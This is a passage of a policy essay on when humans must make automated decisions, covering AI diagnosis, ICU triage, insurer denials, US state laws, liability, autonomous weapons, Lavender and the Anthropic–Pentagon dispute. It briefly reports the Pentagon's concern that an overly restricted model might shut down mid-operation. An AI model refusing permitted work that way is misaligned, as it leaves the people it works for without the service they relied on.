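Ruth, who is 74, arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Someone has to decide what is wrong with her (diagnosis), whether she gets a bed that other patients also need (triage), how to treat her, and whether her insurer will pay (insurance approval). None of these decisions involves condemning anyone, so the best argument for a human judge doesn't apply, and the other arguments apply to some of the decisions more than others. A diagnosis is either right or wrong. Triage weighs one patient's claim against another's, treatment depends on what Ruth wants, and an insurer's refusal can undo what she and her doctor have agreed.

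### Diagnosis

If Ruth has a blood clot in her lung, she most needs someone or something to find it. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which may be better at this than a general physician. The system chooses questions and examinations, uses the answers to decide which tests to order, and revises its list of possible diseases as results arrive.

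In an October 2026 *Science* study, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

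These cases were simulated. Journals choose puzzling cases that have been solved, whereas most breathless patients have something common and some never get a diagnosis. Ruth may also be confused, or play down her chest pain because she wants to go home. The physicians in the study worked without the specialists they would normally consult, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Microsoft plans to compare the system with physicians on real patients at a Boston hospital.

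None of this shows that a doctor's approval would improve the system's diagnoses. The system was wrong on 17 percent of the hard cases, so a reviewer who wrongly changed a tenth of its correct diagnoses would have to fix 49 percent of the wrong ones just to keep overall accuracy the same. Doctors who solved 36 percent of the cases themselves would probably find that hard, unless they were good at the cases the system got wrong.

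Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have tried removing human readers in real programs. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

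Screening with AI could find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts the cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes an increase of more than 18 percent with AI unlikely. False alarms were equally common in both groups. Because the AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas, the trial tested the combined effect of this help and the removal of a reader. It did not measure deaths.

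In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, tested a strategy in which nobody reads the mammograms that an AI classes as low risk. Radiologists also read all the mammograms in the usual way, so no woman's care depended on the AI alone. Compared with the usual reading, the strategy required 63.6 percent less work from radiologists and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it recalled 14.8 percent more women for further tests.

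A hospital can't assume that such results will hold for its own patients. When British screening sites ran Google's mammography system on live cases, the images differed enough from earlier ones that the cutoff needed adjusting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that good evidence supports using AI as a second reader, but not yet as a replacement for the radiologist.

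In ordinary clinics, the clinician who makes the final decision may be what limits the benefit of AI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where staff with three-year diplomas treat most patients. A language model read their notes and warned them about possible mistakes. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0 percent of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. But clinicians with the model wrote better notes and chose more appropriate treatment plans.

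Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5 percent of these cases. The experts thought the clinicians' response was clinically unjustified in 71.6 percent.

Doctors may also lose skills to automation, as pilots do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4 percent afterward. Other changes over that period may have contributed to the drop. Colonoscopy with AI also finds more growths than colonoscopy without it.

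### Three patients and one bed

Suppose Ruth's diagnosis is settled, and three other patients need the last intensive-care bed. A program estimates their prospects perfectly.

| Patient | Chance of survival with the bed | Chance of survival without it | Years left if they survive | Expected life-years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 78 | 90 percent | 50 percent | 8 | 3.2 |
| Ben, 45 | 70 percent | 30 percent | 35 | 14 |
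| Carla, 62 | 40 percent | 5 percent | 20 | 7 |

The last column is the increase in each patient's chance of survival multiplied by the years left. For Ben, this is (0.70 − 0.30) × 35 = 14.

If the hospital ranks patients by their chance of survival with the bed, the order is Ana, Ben, Carla. If it ranks them by life-years gained, the order is Ben, Carla, Ana. If it ranks them by urgency, meaning how likely they are to die without the bed, the order is Carla, Ben, Ana. "Chance of survival" is also ambiguous, because it could mean how much the bed improves a patient's chances, and by that measure Ana and Ben tie at 40 points.

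Even with better predictions, the hospital would still have to choose which list to use. Ranking by life-years favors the young, and ranking by urgency may give the bed to someone who dies anyway. A clinician knows more than most people about what will happen to Carla, but has no special authority on whether Ben's extra decades should count against Ana. If each doctor decided this at the bedside, a patient's survival would depend on which doctor was on duty.

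American states and hospitals wrote protocols for choosing among patients if ventilators ran out. New York's 2015 guidelines, which aimed to save the most lives, used a score of organ function, called for reassessment after 48 and 120 hours, and required random selection between patients with similar prospects. A triage officer or committee would decide in place of the treating doctor, so that the doctor could remain on the patient's side. A University of Pittsburgh policy that many hospitals copied also gave lower priority to patients whose other illnesses were likely to kill them within a few years. Disability advocates objected to this criterion, and some states later narrowed it.

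This was a dispute about values, and it's better to have it before an emergency than during one. In the years before the pandemic, researchers held public forums across Maryland where residents discussed how to allocate ventilators. Public deliberation also needs legal limits to protect minorities. Alabama had an old plan that allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. The state withdrew it in April 2020 after a federal civil rights complaint.

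Once the public has settled the rule, a program can apply it, but a clinician may still notice when it gives the wrong result for a patient. The organ score counts a high level of creatinine in the blood as a sign of kidney failure, but that level may be normal for someone with long-standing kidney disease and a poor measure of the new illness. It is useful for a clinician to correct the score in such a case, but not to replace the public's rule with a personal one. Leaving the rule to the public also relieves the doctor of part of the burden that leads Danaher to favor handing some tragic choices to machines.

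### Treatment and what the patient wants

In treatment decisions, the patient most needs to be in the loop. Suppose Ruth has lung cancer, and chemotherapy would probably give her four more months but make her sick for most of them. She might accept it if she wants to see a grandchild born, or refuse it if she would rather spend one last summer gardening. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the risks that matter to them and about reasonable alternatives.

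A machine might explain the options more patiently than a busy oncologist. But Ruth may say she wants everything done because she thinks her daughter expects it, and a doctor who has known her for years is more likely to notice. If Ruth is unconscious, somebody must decide for her, and a relative who knows her can be asked to defend the choice. These are reasons to involve people who know the patient, but they give less support to requiring a signature from a doctor who has never met her.

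The law usually requires a licensed professional for reasons unrelated to AI. A drug can be dangerous, so most countries let only certain people prescribe it, and those people can lose their licenses for prescribing improperly. Some legislatures have added rules about AI. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan it produces.

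### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

In the United States, an insurer may refuse to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary, even when the patient's doctor has ordered it. Two controversies about software led legislators to intervene.

In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests that didn't match a diagnosis on Cigna's list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that pace, 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Cigna said the process was a simple way to sort claims and that nobody went without treatment because of it, since patients had already received the care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California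 let part of the case proceed.

The second controversy concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company stopped paying for his care based on the program's prediction and pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed two based on the insurance contract to proceed. Neither this ruling nor the one about Cigna decided whether the refusals were wrong.

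The Lokken suit bases its allegation that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate only on refusals that patients appeal, about nine in ten of which are reversed. The suit also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and they probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all refusals. Out of 10,000 refusals, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win, which is little evidence about the other 9,980. The low appeal rate does suggest that appeals are a weak safeguard for patients who have just left the hospital.

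A Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, according to Smart Insurance AI (2026). The rate rose as the company automated more of its reviews, but that alone doesn't prove automation caused the increase.

### California's SB 1120 and similar laws

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software must not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse a request on these grounds. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must explain the refusal and give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible.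 California can fine insurers for violations.

An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that state law already reserved these refusals for clinicians. Doctors also signed Cigna's refusals. SB 1120 mainly adds a description of what the clinician must consider, and 1.2 seconds is too little time to consider it.

Other states have weaker wording. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the sole basis for refusing care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). An insurer might satisfy that rule by having a doctor glance at the program's output. Arizona requires a health care provider to review the request independently before a refusal, according to the same book, under a law that took effect in July 2026 (Arizona Medical Association, *Keeping Healthcare Human*, 2026). Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI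 in adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association. These reports could help regulators find insurers whose refusals suddenly increase.

Seven more states passed laws in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect in January 2027, and the one in Illinois takes effect in January 2028. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that proposes suing states over burdensome AI laws or restricting their federal funding, PYMNTS reports, but such an order doesn't repeal state laws.

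A larger gap comes from an older federal statute, which generally keeps states from applying their insurance laws to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process the claims. These plans cover more than half of Americans with insurance through work. Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in health care by May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

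Under federal rules in force since January 2024, private companies that run Medicare Advantage plans, part of the federal Medicare program for older people, must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient. A physician or other suitable professional must review a refusal before the plan issues it. Federal guidance from February 2024 adds that a plan may not end a patient's nursing care just because an algorithm predicted a shorter stay. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) observes that SB 1120 is consistent with this guidance.

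In January 2026, Medicare also began a trial called WISeR in six states. Private companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments under the traditional government-run program. Only a clinician may refuse a request, but the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves. According to Smart Insurance AI, the consumer group Public Citizen argues that the system denies necessary care without adequate individual review and wants it banned.

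### The machine may approve but not refuse

Under these laws, a machine may approve a request but only a human may refuse it. SB 1120 isn't perfectly clear that software may approve requests, because it says that only a clinician may make a "determination of medical necessity". But it doesn't forbid software to approve them, and since it lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve them, the more natural reading is that software may too.

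The rule makes sense for insurance. A wrongful refusal can harm patients' health, while a wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money. A doctor has already recommended the treatment, so an automatic approval only confirms a human decision. If software approves 8,000 of 10,000 requests, clinicians can also spend five times as long on each of the remaining 2,000 as they could if they had to read them all.

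If an insurer's software approves some requests and sends the rest to clinicians, the clinicians know that the software didn't approve the requests they see, and automation bias may make them expect to refuse. The insurer could reduce this bias by including some requests that the software would have approved. The insurer also controls how readily the software approves requests, and a request waiting for review is in effect refused until someone decides it. California therefore requires most decisions within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours.

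The rule fails when there isn't enough for everyone. Approving Ben for the last bed means refusing Ana and Carla, even if nobody records a refusal. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar limit for a program that helps charities decide which households receive aid. The program may build a queue for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own." If there is only enough money for 300 families, though, the family in 900th place gets nothing, even if no machine has rejected it. In that situation, the person who sets or checks the queue's order matters more than the person who signs refusals.

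It can also be hard to tell which answer is the favorable one. A woman is glad to hear that her mammogram is normal, but a mistaken "normal" may kill her, while a mistaken recall means weeks of worry and another test. The Spanish strategy lets the machine alone decide that a mammogram is normal. Similarly, a patient does not benefit when an insurer approves needless back surgery. A better version of the rule would require a human for whichever outcome does the most harm when it is wrong, if the human can catch the mistakes.

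### Where no clinician decides

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, an AI system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. An assistant in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the images. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a trial of 900 people, the system correctly identified 87.2 percent of those with the disease and 90.7 percent of those without it.

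A specialist might do better, but many people with diabetes never get the yearly eye examination they need, so the realistic alternative is often no test. The disease usually develops slowly enough for next year's test to catch some of what this year's missed. Anyone who tests positive sees a human before treatment. Few of these conditions hold for Ruth in the emergency department, where a missed clot could kill her that night.

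Utah has gone beyond screening by letting an AI renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The state waived some of its usual rules to allow the pilot, which began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI worked alone, and the system would pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

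A renewal is less risky than a first prescription because a clinician originally chose the drug. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills because no appointment is available may have a stroke. But a drug that was right two years ago may now be harming the patient's kidneys, in which case it would be dangerous for the machine to approve the renewal. Patients may also not know that a new symptom matters. Reviewing 250 renewals would reveal a common fault, but if a fault affects one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one case is only about 22 percent.

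### Who is liable

If Ruth's doctor uses an AI and something goes wrong, American courts will generally ask whether the doctor treated her as a reasonably competent doctor would have. Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this standard gives doctors a legal reason to ignore an AI's recommendation when it departs from standard care, which is also when it could improve on that care. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and the AI recommends 30 because of something unusual about Ruth. The doctor may be liable for departing from standard care if the higher dose harms her, but probably not for giving the standard dose if she dies for lack of the higher one.

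That could change as AI becomes part of standard care, since a doctor who ignores a reliable warning may then look careless. Jurors may already see it that way. In an experiment published in 2025 by Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, potential jurors judged doctors more leniently for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care, but showed no similar leniency when doctors rejected its advice to depart from standard care.

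Besides the doctor, a hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence or for choosing a bad system, and a manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A European Union directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in it without proof of fault. Member states must apply the directive from December 9, 2026, and it covers products sold from that date.

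If no clinician reviews an AI system's result, no clinician can be blamed for misjudging it, and the company behind the system is the obvious party to hold liable. The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for its system's performance, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI. An insurer that wrongly refuses care may owe less. Under the federal law on workplace benefits, a patient insured through a private employer can usually recover the cost of the refused treatment, but not damages for harm caused by going without it.

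## Must a human decide to use lethal force?

No treaty requires a human in the loop when an army attacks. International humanitarian law, which governs how war is fought, sets conditions that every attack must meet, whether a soldier or a machine picks the target. The main conditions are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined. The United States has not joined it but considers its basic principles to be customary law.

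### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Suppose a mortar team is firing from the roof of an apartment building. The rule of distinction lets the other side attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians, so it may aim at the team but not the residents. The other side also may not attack a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

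The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule of precaution requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to break the other rules. Here they might use a smaller missile or wait until the team comes down.

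Software can help with parts of this decision. It can often distinguish a tank from a bus in camera images, and the US military has long used programs to estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. A program could estimate the deaths, but someone had to choose the threshold of 30, and that threshold determined only who had to approve a strike, not how many deaths would be excessive.

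Many lawyers think proportionality needs human judgment because it requires comparing civilian lives with military advantage, which have no common unit. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote in 2000 that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh the two differently. It suggested asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided.

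Military advantage also depends on facts that a weapon's sensors can't detect. Destroying the mortar is worth a lot if it is shelling a field hospital, but almost nothing if a ceasefire begins in ten minutes or the army has already decided to leave the district. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli pointed out in 2014 that, to apply the rule, a machine would need constant updates about military plans and operations.

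Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher's "Out of the Loop" (2013) responds to this kind of worry by suggesting that people could do the weighing in advance, setting how much civilian harm to accept for each type of target. This could work for a short mission, because a commander who knows the plan for the next 20 minutes can set a sensible limit. It works badly if the commander sets the limit on Monday and the weapon finds the mortar on Thursday. The need for judgment in context is therefore a good reason to restrict how long and how widely a weapon may search, but a weaker reason to require human approval of every shot, as Asaro wants.

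### Soldiers without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey these rules better than soldiers do. In "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" (2010), he cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

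Arkin's most persuasive point is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a figure raise something in a dark doorway may have half a second to decide whether to shoot, and may die if they wait. An army can risk losing a robot, so the robot can wait until the figure shoots.

He also thinks that stress makes people see what they expect to see. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending toward them.

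Arkin designed a component called an ethical governor, which would check each proposed use of force against constraints taken from the laws of war and block any that violated them. He has supported a moratorium until robots are good enough, and he proposes using them for narrow tasks, such as clearing buildings, alongside soldiers.

A governor depends on the information it receives, so a rule against shooting civilians doesn't help if the vision system misidentifies a crutch as a rifle. Machine vision has improved enormously since 2010, and doubts from that time about whether machines could recognize objects are out of date. But an enemy will try to fool the system, and its training data can't include the future battles in which it will be used.

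Soldiers also commit atrocities under orders, not only out of anger. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the survivors and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked. Robots with Arkin's governor would not have taken part in the massacre. But a government that wanted a massacre could remove the governor much more easily than it could overcome its soldiers' consciences.

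These objections don't refute Arkin's claim about a particular weapon in a particular setting. A robot that clears buildings might still kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, although Sparrow would object that nobody would be responsible for the deaths it caused.

### Speed, jamming and missile defense

The military case for autonomy is mainly about time. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies just above the water at 900 meters per second, and the ship's radar first detects it 27 kilometers away. The crew has 30 seconds to respond, or three seconds per missile if ten arrive together.

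For decades, warships have carried guns such as the American Phalanx that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves once the crew switches them to automatic. The crew is "on the loop", meaning it supervises the gun and can stop it. If the crew had to approve each shot, the ship would probably sink. Few people object to these guns, because the guns shoot at missiles and operate in a small area for a short time.

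Even missile defense can kill the wrong people, and a human in the loop may not prevent it. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the British jet had about a minute to decide after the system classified it as a missile aimed at the battery.

Jamming is another argument for letting drones attack without human approval. A remotely piloted drone needs a connection to its pilot, and both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals. A drone that must wait for permission is useless once the connection fails. One solution is for the pilot to choose a target and let software steer the drone over the last stretch. Another is to control the drone through a long fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the drone's range and can snag. Both solutions leave the choice of target to a person. A drone that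 searches an area and attacks whatever matches its target description removes that choice altogether, so jamming is a good argument for it only where neither solution works.

A third argument is that human operators are scarce. If one operator supervises 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has 12 seconds per target. An army could add operators or launch fewer drones, but it will be reluctant to do so if its enemy has not.

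These arguments justify some autonomy, though much less than critics fear or some generals may want. A gun can shoot down missiles without being able to find and attack people, so a rule could permit autonomous missile defense while forbidding autonomous attacks on people.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known dispute about AI in targeting concerns Lavender, an Israeli program that left people in the loop. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published an investigation of it based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the program scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

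The officers said the army had checked a sample and found that the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. They said they often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One called the human role a rubber stamp. They also said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

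The Israeli army denied this. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law, and that the army assesses proportionality separately for each strike.

If the officers are right, checking all 37,000 names would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work for one person. About 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. Checking the target's sex would have caught almost none of these mistakes, because most of the people wrongly marked would also have been men. Such a check would be hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. If the army is right, Lavender was ordinary decision support and the analysts did their jobs.

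In both accounts a person approved each strike, so both would satisfy a rule that required only approval. To tell which account is accurate, an investigator would need records of how long the analysts took, what they looked at and how often they rejected a name. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon system, because people approved the targets and pilots dropped the bombs, so a ban on such weapons would not have affected it.

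The reported limit of 15 or 20 deaths is the kind of number Schmitt and Thurnher imagined people setting in advance. If the officers' account is accurate, people set it without any input from the program. People can set a very permissive standard for what counts as excessive, and a human in the loop then applies it thousands of times.

### What the United Nations talks have agreed

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. In 1995, its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, so the convention can restrict a weapon early. But its members decide by consensus, which gives each a veto.

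In 2019, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to the weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability can't be transferred to machines. The principles also allow people to interact with a weapon in various ways and at various stages of its life, so a state could accept all 11 and still have nobody in the loop when the weapon attacks.

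The members later asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The group finished on September 5. According to Human Rights Watch, its final report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, includes restrictions on systems that can't comply with international humanitarian law, and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment.

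This goes further than the 2019 principles, but the report doesn't say how much control is enough. It also lost several provisions because Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes:

- References to design and development disappeared, which leaves less to say about engineers who build a weapon that no commander can understand.
- The text now concerns only humanitarian law and not the rest of international law, so it has little bearing on an armed police robot in peacetime.
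- A reference to ethical considerations is gone, and with it the most obvious place for objections like those of Heyns and Asaro.
- The words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone too.

The last cut may matter most, because commanders can't judge whether an attack will be proportionate unless they can predict roughly what the weapon will do. The tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires someone who understands the system. A text that requires human judgment but omits what makes good judgment possible is hard to enforce, even though states can easily sign it.

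#### The November review conference

The convention's members then had to decide at a review conference in Geneva what to do with the report. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the diplomat in charge of the question, had proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted a draft a year earlier. Løvold (2026) describes both plans in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold also reports that 163 countries had voted for a resolution on October 29, and treats the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls.

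The conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write "an international instrument". The members will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The treaty's supporters, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argue that states wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. In September, Human Rights Watch had used a different measure, support for starting negotiations, and counted 76. Seventy of those 76 belonged to the convention, about 55 percent of its 128 members, and could have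 started negotiations if it decided by majority vote.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. It had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule made a treaty mandate impossible.

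Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, has wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. The treaty would limit the types of target other autonomous weapons could attack and where and for how long they could operate, and would require that a person be able to intervene. These rules would permit the guns that protect ships. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC, 2026). Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

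Russia is right that existing law already prohibits autonomous attacks that cause excessive harm to civilians. But the law doesn't specify how many hours a weapon may search without supervision, or how well a commander must understand the weapon. Each state can answer these questions in its own favor. A treaty could settle them, at least for its members.

A treaty would be difficult to enforce, because the difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a single software setting, which a soldier could change soon after an inspection. Supporters could negotiate the treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several European countries that border Russia decided to leave it in 2025. But the ban greatly reduced the trade in landmines, so a treaty without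 the major powers might still do some good.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

No treaty specifies how much human control is required, so each country decides for itself. The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

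Journalists have sometimes described this as a requirement for a human in the loop, but the directive contains no such requirement and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The US government has said that the meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the circumstances. The judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't have to include choosing each target. A commander who sends a weapon to spend an hour destroying any tanks it finds in an empty desert might therefore comply without seeing any of the tanks.

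The directive does require realistic testing and training, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases from sudden attacks by targeting equipment such as incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

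This is a sensible way to examine a weapon, because it requires evidence about the whole system before anyone uses it. Its weakness is that the Pentagon writes the rule, applies it and can change it. The department has been under orders since June 2026 to rewrite the directive, but as of early December it doesn't appear to have published a new version. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change, but the Pentagon doesn't need Congress's consent to make one.

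### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic lost its place as a military supplier when it tried to restrict autonomous weapons through a contract. American defense and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, on terms that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the models.

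In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company didn't believe Claude could yet make decisions to kill reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. Anthropic did not argue that machines must never make such decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

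Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the military to sabotage or similar threats. He warned that he might instead invoke a law that could compel the company to provide its services without restrictions.

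Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

#### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticizing the government's views on AI, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after calling it a threat. Lin did not rule on whether a machine may choose whom to kill. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from whichever company it likes, so it could legally have ended the contract over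 the same disagreement. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it rejected an essential contract term, not because of what it said. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law behind the designation was meant for saboteurs and didn't cover a supplier that openly enforces limits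 on how customers use its product.

The courts therefore disagreed about why the government acted, and they also applied different laws. The second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the court will agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

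#### Who should set the limit

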